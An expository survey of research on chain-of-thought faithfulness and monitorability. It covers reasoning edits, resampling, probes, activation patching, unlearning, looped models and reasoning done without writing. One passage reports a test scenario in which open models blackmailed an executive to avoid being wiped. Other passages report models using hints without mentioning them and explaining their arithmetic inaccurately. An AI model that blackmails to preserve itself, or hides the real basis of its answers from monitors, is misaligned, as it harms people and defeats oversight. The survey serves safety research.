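The math problems had received different kinds of mistakes from the other two sets, so Jia and Mu also swapped the kinds of mistakes. Verbal mistakes, such as a confident assertion of a wrong answer, misled the model in 6.5 percent of cases on the easy math, while wrong numbers misled it in 64.5 percent of cases on harder, multistep arithmetic. Task difficulty mattered far more than the kind of mistake, which fits METR's argument that models need written reasoning mainly for problems they cannot solve without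 it.

### RFEval

A model's answer can change when its reasoning is edited and still contradict the new reasoning, so Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, require two conditions for reasoning to count as faithful. They collected 7,186 problems in seven areas, including code, math, law and the review of scientific papers. For each problem, OpenAI's o3 wrote a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong conclusion. Han and colleagues placed this argument at the start of a model's reasoning and let the model continue.

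The first condition is a consistent stance. The reasoning, any explanation and the answer must all support the same conclusion, unless the model points out what was wrong before it changes course. This must hold both in the original output *o* and in the output *o*′ that follows the inserted argument. The other condition is causal influence: the inserted argument must change the conclusion of the model's own reasoning, or its answer, or both. Writing χ for consistency and κ for influence, each 1 if the output meets the condition and 0 if not, the score for one problem is

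RF = χ(*o*) · χ(*o*′) · κ(*o*, *o*′).

Han and colleagues tested 12 open models. They counted only problems where the inserted argument opposed the model's original conclusion, because on other problems an unchanged answer would not show whether the argument had influenced the model.

| Model | Faithful outputs |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B | 68.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 64.2% |
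| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 61.4% |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 58.7% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 58.5% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 56.5% |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 27.5% |
| Magistral-Small | 26.1% |

Overall, about half of the outputs were faithful. Code and math scored lowest, at 24 and 28 percent, and legal questions highest, at 70 percent. Model size was a poor predictor of faithfulness, but training affected it. Two model families, MiMo and Olmo 3, scored about 60 percent after training on example outputs. Adding reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards correct final answers, lowered their scores to 46 and 51 percent. Han and colleagues suggest that such rewards do nothing to keep a model's reasoning consistent with its answer.

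Most failures came from inconsistency after the insertion, while the unedited outputs were rarely inconsistent. The gpt-oss models and Magistral often abandoned the inserted argument without explaining what was wrong with it. Their low scores may therefore reflect how they treat arguments they did not write more than how they use their own. The formula also counts a model as unfaithful if it explains the flaw and returns to its original conclusion, because κ = 0 even though the output meets the consistency condition.

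### Regenerating from a sentence

Instead of writing a replacement sentence themselves, testers can have the model write one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure how much a sentence matters by generating 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, where the model may write something else. They discard continuations in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one, and then compare the final answers. The sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

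importance = Σ *P*(*a*) ln(*P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*))

The sum runs over all final answers *a*, where *P* is the distribution of answers without the sentence and *Q* is the distribution with it. Suppose 80 percent of continuations reach the right answer with the sentence and 30 percent without it, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. If the sentence made no difference, the importance would be 0.

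Bogdan and colleagues applied this to 20 long solutions that a distilled version of R1 wrote for hard math problems. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step mattered most. Calculations mattered less because the plan had often already determined them.

One problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20, which is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. In sentence 13, the model switched to a plan to convert the number to decimal and then to binary, which led to the correct answer, 19. Regeneration showed a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence. A truncation test missed this effect because the model had only just chosen the method and could not yet give the result.

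Removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, since the model can express it again a few lines later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample repeatedly until the idea stops reappearing, and call the number of rounds this takes the idea's resilience. In their scenario, a company's AI agent learns from e-mails that an executive is having an affair and will wipe the agent at 5 p.m. Four open models sometimes blackmailed him, and their reasoning included sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." These sentences disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the rate of blackmail. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had more influence. The stated motive thus seems to have been a weak cause, though Macar and colleagues caution that an internal drive could operate without appearing in the text.

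The researchers also used resampling to study how a hint affects a model's answer when the model follows the hint without mentioning it. They took reasoning that a model had written after seeing a professor's suggestion and cut it off at various points. They then gave the partial reasoning to the same model, along with the question but not the suggestion. The more of the reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the suggested answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to double-check. Reasoning that doesn't mention a hint can therefore still lead the model toward the suggested answer.

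Something similar happened when Qwen3-8B read identical résumés under names typical of Black women or white men. The name affected how often certain remarks appeared in the model's reasoning, and those differences accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect on the decision. This estimate comes from a regression, and the pattern was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés. If it holds for the hiring model that writes "too little experience", the applicant's gender makes that sentence more likely, and the sentence then helps cause the rejection.

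### Redundant steps and late steps

Generating hundreds of continuations for every sentence takes a lot of compute. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, tested 16 models, including commercial ones, with a method that needs less. They deleted one sentence at a time and counted how often the answer changed, which they call necessity. They also showed the model each sentence alone and counted how often it gave the original answer, which they call sufficiency.

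When GPT-5.4 judged whether a film review was positive, deleting a sentence of its reasoning changed the answer 0.1 percent of the time. Reasoning can still be useful as a whole when deleting one sentence rarely changes the answer. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2 percent of math problems without reasoning and 96 percent with it, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only 1.4 percent of the time, evidently because the remaining sentences contained enough to reach the result.

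OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest necessity, 74 to 88 percent on five of six tasks, which Basu and Chakraborty take as a sign of genuine reasoning. Its sufficiency on the film reviews gives reason to doubt this. Given only one sentence of its reasoning, the model gave its original answer just 1.6 percent of the time, whereas guessing between "positive" and "negative" would match about half the time. Perhaps it often gave neither answer when the reasoning looked incomplete.

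A step's position also affects how much it influences the answer. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step, removed everything after it, and measured how strongly the model preferred the correct answer over the highest-scoring wrong one. If *m* is this margin with the intact reasoning and *m*′ is the margin after the edit, the step's influence is 100 × (*m* − *m*′) / |*m*|. A margin that falls from 4 to 1 gives an influence of 75 percent.

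They report that influence typically peaks 70 to 85 percent of the way through the reasoning and then drops sharply, perhaps because the model has settled on its answer by then. The evidence for a general rule is weak, since they tested only three older models, with at most 9 billion parameters, on three tasks. On a 16-step logic task, influence peaked at the last step in two of the models. In the third, Gemma 2 9B, corrupted reasoning increased the preference for the correct answer. Since the test also removes all later steps, a small effect at step 10 could mean that step 10 doesn't affect the answer or that the first nine steps were already enough to determine it.

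### Mistakes that the model repairs

The duck problem shows how a test can make useful reasoning appear to have no effect on the answer. If the model notices an inserted mistake and corrects for it, the answer stays the same, just as it would if the model had ignored its reasoning.

Models can make such repairs without mentioning them. In Phan and colleagues' experiments, three R1 models gave the correct answer in 55 to 78 percent of edited grade-school math problems even though their reasoning still ended in a wrong result. They openly corrected the mistake in fewer than 6 percent. To test whether the models had simply solved the problem again when they answered, Phan and colleagues hid the original question, leaving only the damaged reasoning. The models still recovered. They also recovered on newly written problems, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation.

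The same models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. Phan and colleagues found such recoveries in under 2 percent of all unedited runs, but most of those runs contained no mistake. When the reasoning did end in a wrong result, the final answer was right about 7 to 11 percent of the time. That is far below the rate for inserted mistakes, although problems that a model gets wrong on its own are probably harder for it. A tester who looked only at inserted mistakes would conclude that these models' answers depend little on their reasoning, even though the answers mostly follow it in ordinary use.

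Reading the continuation does not reliably show whether the model silently repaired the mistake or was indifferent to it. When Jia and Mu varied the instructions to the model that judged their transcripts, the share of unharmed answers it classed as silently bypassing the mistake ranged from 4 to 89 percent. Two people using a fixed definition agreed almost perfectly, but they too could only classify what the model wrote, and silent repair and indifference look the same in the text.

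Models seem to react more to a mistake edited into their reasoning than to any suspicion of tampering. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, found that recent reasoning models were only slightly able to detect edits to their reasoning, and were no better at detecting them in their own reasoning than in another model's.

### Text the model would not have written

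Editing can also make reasoning look important when it normally has no effect on the answer. A model can respond to any text in its context, so an inserted sentence may change its answer even if the model would never have written that sentence itself. The change shows how the model responds to the inserted text rather than how it normally reaches its answers.

In the simplest case, the model copies an answer stated in its reasoning. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) separated the reasoning from the final line, which states the answer. A model with 8 billion parameters was right 98.7 percent of the time when the reasoning was flawed but the final line was correct, and only 35.3 percent of the time when the reasoning was correct but the final line was wrong. A tester who corrupts reasoning that includes such a line could therefore see a large effect even if the model ignored every step before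 that line.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) reports that four open models rarely caught their own mistakes, but that inserting expressions of uncertainty into their reasoning steered them away from wrong paths. The models can evidently use such warnings. Because they seldom produce useful ones themselves, this result is not evidence that their own expressions of confidence guide their behavior.

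Unnatural text can also have too little effect. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern. Handwritten sentences barely changed how often the models blackmailed, while similar sentences sampled from the model at that point reduced the rate by up to 100 percent. In math problems, the handwritten sentences were more disruptive, leaving the surrounding reasoning unaffected in 9 percent of cases, compared with 32 percent for sampled ones. A tester therefore cannot apply a fixed correction for artificial wording. Sampling the replacement from the model avoids this problem but limits the test to reasoning the model might have produced anyway. It also still changes only the text, which can give a different estimate of a step's influence than replacing the activations behind it.

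## When the answer is settled

Editing a late step of the reasoning won't change the answer if the model has already settled on it. To find out when a model settles, testers measure which answer it is most likely to give at successive points in its reasoning. In forced answering, they cut the text off and ask for an answer, as in Lanham and colleagues' truncation test, then record the probability of each option. They can also use a probe to estimate the eventual answer from the model's activations, without changing the text.

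The commitment point is the earliest point after which the favored answer stays the same. If *a*ₜ is the most probable answer after step *t*, and the reasoning has *T* steps, the commitment point is the smallest *t* for which

*a*ₜ = *a*ₜ₊₁ = … = *a*_T.

Suppose two models answer the question "Which of these is prime: 87, 91 or 97?" and write identical reasoning. The probabilities in this example are invented.

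| Step | What both models write | First model: 87 | First model: 91 | First model: 97 | Second model: 97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 87 is 3 × 29 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 91 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 91 is 7 × 13 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 97 is not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
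| 5 | So the answer is 97 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The first model favors 91 until step 3, where it writes down the factors and reaches its commitment point. The second model, which may have memorized the primes below 100, reaches its commitment point before it writes anything. Nobody could distinguish the two models by reading their text. A tester can also identify a commitment point only afterward. By step 2, the first model had favored 91 in three readings in a row, with growing confidence, and it still changed its answer in step 3.

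### Reasoning past the decision

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for models of the second kind. They tested DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b with forced answers and probes, and compared both methods with a reader, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that was given only the text. The reader either named the answer the reasoning had reached so far or replied that the reasoning had not reached one. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, probably because no one token reliably carries the answer through a long text. The researchers therefore used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token's activation when combining them.

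The questions came from two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall, while GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions that tend to take several steps. On MMLU-Redux, the probes and forced answers were accurate from the beginning, well before the reader could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started near chance and improved gradually.

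Boppana and colleagues quantified this by comparing how steeply the probe's and the reader's accuracy rose over the course of the reasoning. For example, if the probe's accuracy climbed steadily from 0.80 to 0.95 and the reader's from 0.10 to 0.95, the slopes would differ by 0.70. A difference near zero means that the text and the activations gain information about the answer at the same rate. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on science questions. For gpt-oss, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the two accuracies rose at different rates even on the hard science questions.

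In 215 of R1's 522 responses to recall questions, the probe predicted the final answer with at least 90 percent confidence from start to finish. On one of the questions, which asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe predicted the eventual answer with over 90 percent confidence as soon as the prompt ended. R1 still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and went through all four options three times.

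Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, but it need not involve pretense. They point out that training mainly rewards correct final answers. This encourages relevant, mostly true text, but does little to encourage brevity or an early statement of confidence.

Difficulty also depends on the model. On the same recall questions, the answer was harder to read early in the reasoning of smaller versions of R1. With the smallest, which has 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. This fits Lanham and colleagues' finding that larger models relied less on their reasoning.

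### Settled answers that change

A probe can predict the final answer without detecting a decision, because it may have learned which option R1 tends to choose on questions of a certain kind. Forced answering has a different weakness, because the model may work out the answer only when it is forced to give one. The two methods agreed on the recall questions, so the information R1 needed was probably available at the start, but R1 may still have been able to change its answer.

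In the prime number example, both models already favor 97 before they check it for small factors in step 4. The check doesn't change their answer, but it would have if they had found a factor. A test that measures only changes in the favored answer cannot distinguish such a check from padding.

R1 sometimes overturned an answer that looked settled. One question asked what a short piece of code prints in Python 3. The probe first favored an option that follows the rules of Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90 percent as R1 went through the choices. At step 38, R1 considered the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option. Boppana and colleagues counted only responses in which confidence never fell below 90 percent, so the 215 responses exclude all cases like this and don't show how often an early preference lasts.

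When Boppana and colleagues stopped R1 as soon as the probe was 95 percent confident and used the probe's answer, they kept 97 percent of the original performance on recall questions and saved 68 percent of the tokens. On science questions, stopping at 80 percent confidence also kept 97 percent of the performance and saved half the tokens. Most of the later text therefore made no difference to the result. The two tests also differ less than the slopes suggest, since stopping early saved so many tokens on science questions too.

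If R1 expressed doubt only for show, it should do so just as often when it is confident as when it is not. Gemini marked the steps in which R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization. There were 2.0 of these per 100 steps in the 215 confident responses and 4.5 per 100 in the others. This is evidence that R1's doubts partly track its uncertainty, but the difference is far too small to support the claim in the paper's abstract that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief.

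The timing is even less clear. On recall questions, R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a shift in the probe's reading as it did elsewhere. This pattern did not hold on science questions, and in gpt-oss the written change of mind tended to come before the shift. The results also depended heavily on how many steps counted as "after". In some cases, writing down a doubt may itself change the answer.

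### What a model can work out without writing

A model that can find an answer without writing anything doesn't have to show how it got there. For a long time, the design of transformers limited how often models could solve hard problems without writing.

A model might have to find where a chain of 50 lookups ends in a scrambled list in which each number points to another. No lookup can start before the previous one has finished. If each takes four layers, a network with 100 layers can complete at most 25 before it has to produce a token. Attention to earlier tokens doesn't extend the chain, because each layer reads only what the layers below it have computed at those positions. But if the model writes down the result of the 25th lookup, that token enters at the first layer, and the model can do another 25. Fifty independent lookups would be much easier, because the network could do many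 of them in parallel.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 position paper, used this limit to argue that long serial reasoning has to pass through the written text, where people can read it. METR's results support this for clues that were too hard for a model to use without writing out its reasoning. However, *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports interventions on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families in which the model needed the text to reach its answer, but the text didn't reveal what drove that answer. A model may have to write down some of its steps and still leave out the one a tester is looking for.

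Researchers measure how much a model can do unaided by telling it to answer immediately and seeing how hard a problem it can solve. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures difficulty in two ways. One is how long a person takes to solve the problem. The researchers measured some of these times and had a model estimate the rest. The other is how many tokens of reasoning o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, uses in its shortest successful attempt out of eight.

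The researchers then fit a curve to the model's success rate. With *t* for the human solving time, it has the form

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log *t*,

where *p* is the probability that the model succeeds. The time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The same method works with tokens in place of time.

The horizon measures how much a model can leave unwritten, but not how long a chain of dependent steps it can follow. A network with a ten-minute horizon does not necessarily perform ten minutes' worth of human steps, because it may recall a result that a person has to derive, or do in parallel what a person does in sequence.

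In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt found that Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes on math problems. The horizon had been doubling every nine months. The minutes are approximate because Greenblatt had Opus itself estimate how long the problems would take a typical entrant in a high-school mathematics competition.

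The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since found a much larger increase. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes, without any written working. The models AISI had tested earlier managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes at most. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than the team had anticipated.

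Greenblatt's trend would have put the best model at about seven or eight minutes when Astra came out in September 2026. The comparison is rough because the two sets of figures use different problems and imagined students, but only a very large error would reconcile 40 minutes with the old trend. In further support, *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) quotes OpenAI's documentation as stating that the set of tasks Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded".

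### Better prediction, less writing

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) traces this ability largely to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The usual measure of success at this stage is perplexity. If the model gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens in a text the probability *p*ᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ).

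A model that gives every token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If the probability rises to one half, the perplexity falls to 2. OpenAI's researchers found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought, and that some changes to the architecture also help. They call this ability an imperfect proxy for how much a reader can learn from a model's text, but they still expect the text to become less informative as models grow more capable.

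One likely reason is that published text often leaves out intermediate steps. A textbook may state the solution to an equation without deriving it. To predict the solution well, a network has to compute it within its layers, because it can't write out the steps first.

In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), draganover compiles further evidence that perplexity is strongly correlated with what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and concludes that lowering perplexity increases this ability. The correlation alone does not establish this, because larger networks and better data could improve both. But the consequence is much the same for someone who relies on reading a model's reasoning, because developers are unlikely to stop making their models better at prediction.

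### Looped models

Developers can also relax the limit on serial steps directly. A looped model sends its activations through the same layers several times before it produces a token. If *L*₁ layers run once and *L*₂ layers run *T* times, the effective depth is *L*₁ + *TL*₂. ByteDance's Ouro-2.6B runs all 48 of its layers four times, which gives it an effective depth of 192. The 100-layer network that could chain 25 lookups could chain 100 if it ran all its layers four times.

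News reports claimed that Astra has a looped design, but Davies and Bearman note that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. According to *万字详解GPT-6 Astra*, published by the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded that the depth of computation in current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, extra depth is unlikely to explain the whole jump in unwritten reasoning. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026), which the site also published in translation, argues that chains of thought are shorter because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, not because of loops. This plausibly explains shorter reasoning, but not how a model solves hard problems with no written reasoning.

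In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) varied the number of loops within the same model to test their effect. In five of their eight tasks, the prompt included the correct answer as the user's guess, and they used another model to check whether the reasoning attributed the answer to that guess. Their score adjusts for questions the model would have got right anyway. Suppose the model is right 50 percent of the time without the guess and 80 percent with it. Then at least 30/80, or 37.5 percent, of its correct answers are due to the guess. If the reasoning attributes the answer to the guess in 30 percent of correct answers, the score is 30/37.5, or 80 percent.

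The changes were clearest when the prompt included an instruction not to mention the guess. These scores are for Ouro-1.4B, which uses four loops by default.

| Task | Four loops | Eight loops |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9% | 41.8% |
| Science | 40.8% | 23.6% |
| Engineering | 54.4% | 43.6% |

Scores on the other five tasks stayed roughly stable. Accuracy and reasoning length did not fully explain the declines. With more loops, the model may have been able to use the guess internally without writing about it. Or it may have become better at following the instruction, which would also lower the scores.

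Wang and colleagues also compared looped models with ordinary ones of similar size or depth and found no sign that the looped ones revealed systematically less. The models also differed in training, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The looped models available for such tests are small, and a larger one might make better use of its loops.

*Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a looped model with only 7 million parameters that solved 97.9 percent of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles. Its performance kept improving beyond 20,000 effective steps of computation. Earlier looped models often got worse if they ran for too long, because later loops overwrote correct deductions and sometimes undid a finished solution. A settled answer can therefore also change inside the network, with no written step like R1's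 step 38 to show it.

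## Replacing the internal states behind a reasoning step

An edited step often contradicts the prompt, and the model may correct it. A tester with access to the activations can instead leave the text unchanged and replace the internal state behind the step. The answer then shows whether that state carries the step's content forward.

### Patching a two-step lookup

Suppose a prompt contains three made-up facts: Tavo's brother is Belin, Belin's boss is Orsk, and Kemmy's boss is Rudan. The prompt asks who the boss of Tavo's brother is. In the clean run, the model writes "Step 1: Belin" and "Step 2: Orsk", and answers Orsk. For the counterfactual run, the tester changes one fact, so that Tavo's brother is Kemmy. The model now writes "Step 1: Kemmy" and "Step 2: Rudan", and answers Rudan.

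The tester stores the activations that the network computes at one layer for the name "Kemmy" in step 1. The tester then repeats the clean run up to the end of step 1, but overwrites the activations for "Belin" with the stored ones:

*h*(ℓ, *i*) in the clean run ← *h*(ℓ, *i*) in the counterfactual run,

where ℓ is the layer and *i* runs over the tokens of the name. The text still reads "Belin". From there, the model writes step 2 and the answer without further interference.

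| Run | Brother in the prompt | Name written in step 1 | State behind step 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Belin | Belin | Belin | Orsk |
| Counterfactual | Kemmy | Kemmy | Kemmy | Rudan |
| Patched | Belin | Belin | Kemmy | Rudan, if the model uses that state |

Both prompts name Kemmy's boss, so the patched run has the information needed to reach Rudan. If the answer stays Orsk, the model may not have used step 1, or it may have looked up the brother again in the prompt, which still names Belin. Any third name means the patch disrupted the computation.

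Counting wrong answers can't distinguish a patch that merely confuses the model from one that changes the content it reasons with. Almost any damage to a network lowers its accuracy, so a drop shows only that something at those tokens matters. A confused model is much less likely to give the specific answer the tester predicted. If the prompt mentions 20 names and the patch merely confuses the model, about one wrong answer in 19 will be Rudan. If most of the answers change to Rudan, the content "Kemmy" must have passed from the patched tokens into the answer.

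### Patches and text edits compared

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, ran this test on lookups of two to six steps. They used invented words so that the models could not have memorized the facts. They kept only runs in which the model answered correctly and in the right format. The table shows how often Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, switched to the predicted answer.

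| Intervention | Switches to the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations in at a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% |

The patch on the prompt sets a ceiling on the effect, because the model then writes all of its reasoning from the altered fact. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane put the effect of the stated steps at about 96 percent of this ceiling, though the figures above work out to 93 percent. In another control, they patched in a name that came from a different problem and did not appear in the current prompt. The model answered with that name in only 1 to 15 percent of cases, so it was not just repeating whatever they inserted.

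The choice of layer matters because a patch can affect later tokens only if they still take information from the step after that layer. Patches worked best in the early and middle layers and had no effect from layer 20 of 36 onward, presumably because later tokens had already picked up the name by then. In the lowest layers, a patch does little more than swap one word for another, so the main result comes from layer 8.

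The smaller Qwen3-1.7B switched to the predicted answer in 54.8 percent of cases at its best middle layer. Its switch rate fell from 68 percent on two-step problems to 30 percent on six-step ones, while the larger model stayed between 75 and 79 percent throughout. A weak model's answer seems to depend less on its steps when the problem is longer. However, the smaller model produced only 120 usable runs out of 250, and two models from one family are too few to establish a trend with size.

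Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much models depend on their reasoning. They compared editing the text with patching the internal states, step by step, and found 111 cases in which only the edit produced the predicted answer and 14 in which only the patch did. The gap was widest on two-step problems, at 20 percentage points, and narrowed to 7 on six-step problems.

Another possible explanation for the gap is that the patch understates the dependence. An edit changes the step at every layer, but a patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it. The patch also loses part of a name when the two names have different numbers of tokens. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane note that an edit, unlike a patch, is visible in the context. Until someone patches several layers at once, 77 and 88 percent are better read as two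 estimates of the same dependence than as a true value and an inflated one.

The model writes the remaining steps after the patch, so the change can reach the answer through the new text of step 2, not only through the model's internal states. In a lookup, the model does little more than copy names from one step to the next. Its stated steps might matter less in mathematics or programming, where a model can often reach a result in several ways.

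### Removing a step from the weights

Made-up facts are also unusual in that the model can find them only in the text. When a step states something the model learned in training, the model can still use that knowledge after the step is deleted, because it remains in the weights. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, argue that text edits can therefore understate how faithful the reasoning is. This is compatible with the lookup results, which come from problems whose facts are not also stored in the weights.

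Suppose a model answers that a suit of armor conducts electricity and writes "armor is made of metal" as one step of its reasoning. Tutek and colleagues make the model unlearn that step by training it further so that the step's content words become less probable, with a penalty that keeps its predictions on other steps close to the original. They change only one matrix in the small neural network of each layer, because earlier work suggests that models store facts there. Then they ask the question again and have the model answer without reasoning. They repeat this for each step, always starting from the original model. If unlearning at least one step changes the answer, they count the whole chain of thought as faithful.

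They applied this to four small models and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Between 22 and 71 percent of the chains counted as faithful, depending on the model and the questions. In 12 of the 16 combinations, this percentage was higher than the one they found by inserting a mistake into the text. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a set of school science questions, unlearning changed the answer in 39.6 percent of cases, and an inserted mistake changed it in 16.2 percent.

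Retraining can also change answers by damaging the model in general, so Tutek and colleagues checked 20 other questions from the same set after each unlearning. For that Llama model, 98.3 percent of those answers stayed the same. A chain has about five steps, so the probability of at least one accidental change across them is about 1 − 0.983⁵, or 8 percent, well below 39.6 percent.

An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the training may have failed to remove the knowledge, or other knowledge may have led the model to the same answer. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rates as a lower bound. They also asked people to rate how strongly each step supported the answer. These ratings correlated at only 0.15 with the effect of unlearning the step, so readers are poor judges of which steps affect the model's answer.

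Some answers may have changed only because training taught the model to avoid them directly. Chains often end with a step that names the answer, and training a model to make that step less probable could have this effect. Excluding such steps from the count would show how many of the changed answers this explains.

The method also tests less than its name suggests, because the model gives its new answer without writing any reasoning. The result shows whether the model's unwritten computation uses the knowledge stated in the original reasoning, but not whether the written text had any effect. The test therefore covers only questions that the model answers the same way with and without reasoning, which are the questions where written reasoning is least likely to be necessary. Zaman and Srivastava also had to adopt this restriction when they used the test.

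### Ablating shared concepts

Retraining a model for every step is slow. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also compare answers with and without reasoning, but they change activations instead of weights. They use a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to express each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Each direction, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognizable concept.

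The model answers a question once directly and once after writing its reasoning. Wang and colleagues list the features that are active just before the answer in both runs. They subtract these shared features from the activation in the direct run and measure how much the probability of the answer falls:

Δ*p* = *P*(answer) − *P*(answer without the shared features).

If the answer has a probability of 0.9 before the ablation and 0.2 after it, Δ*p* is 0.7.

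In Qwen3-8B, the shared features were essential on easy science questions, with an average Δ*p* of 0.92 across layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average was only 0.15 on a set of logic questions. Removing the same number of unshared features had much less effect, at most about 0.18 in Qwen3-8B and 0.07 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Overlap between the two runs barely predicted these effects. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54 percent had an above-median Δ*p*, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. A model can thus represent much the same concepts with and without reasoning, even when those concepts contribute little to its answer. Some of the concepts that affected the answer never appeared in the written reasoning.

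One of the low scores comes from a question about what a student should measure to find out which soil a plant grows best in. Gemma 2 2B wrote that the student should measure the type of soil, which was not an option. It dismissed the height of the plants as unrelated but then chose it, which was the correct answer. Δ*p* was 0.18, compared with an average of 0.48 for this model on such questions.

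Like any test that only measures damage, this one is weak because it does not predict a specific new answer. The controls with other features help, but removing the strongest features of the direct run lowered the probability about as much as removing the shared ones. The shared features may therefore matter because they are strong, whether or not the reasoning also uses them. Δ*p* also cannot exceed the answer's starting probability, so a low score can mean that this probability was already low.

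### Steps that the model does not write

If a reasoning step doesn't appear in the text, a tester has to find the internal state that represents it before replacing it. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. It used attribution graphs, which the companion paper *Circuit Tracing* introduces.

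The researchers first train a replacement model, which imitates the small neural networks inside each layer but computes with features that people can often interpret. Haiku's replacement has 30 million features, few of which are active at once. The researchers then draw a graph for a given prompt, with points for the active features and arrows for how strongly each one raises or lowers the others and the output. They delete the points with little influence and group the remaining ones that have related meanings. Because the graph describes an imitation, it is only a hypothesis about how Haiku works. To test it, they suppress or activate the same features in Haiku itself.

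Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to produce "Austin". The graph also shows a more direct shortcut. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is the same kind of evidence as the switch to Rudan, but for a step that Haiku never wrote down.

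Haiku's explanation of its own arithmetic did not match the graph. To add 36 and 59, Haiku used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other got the last digit from a memorized rule that numbers ending in 6 and 9 have a sum ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, "carried the 1" and then added the tens.

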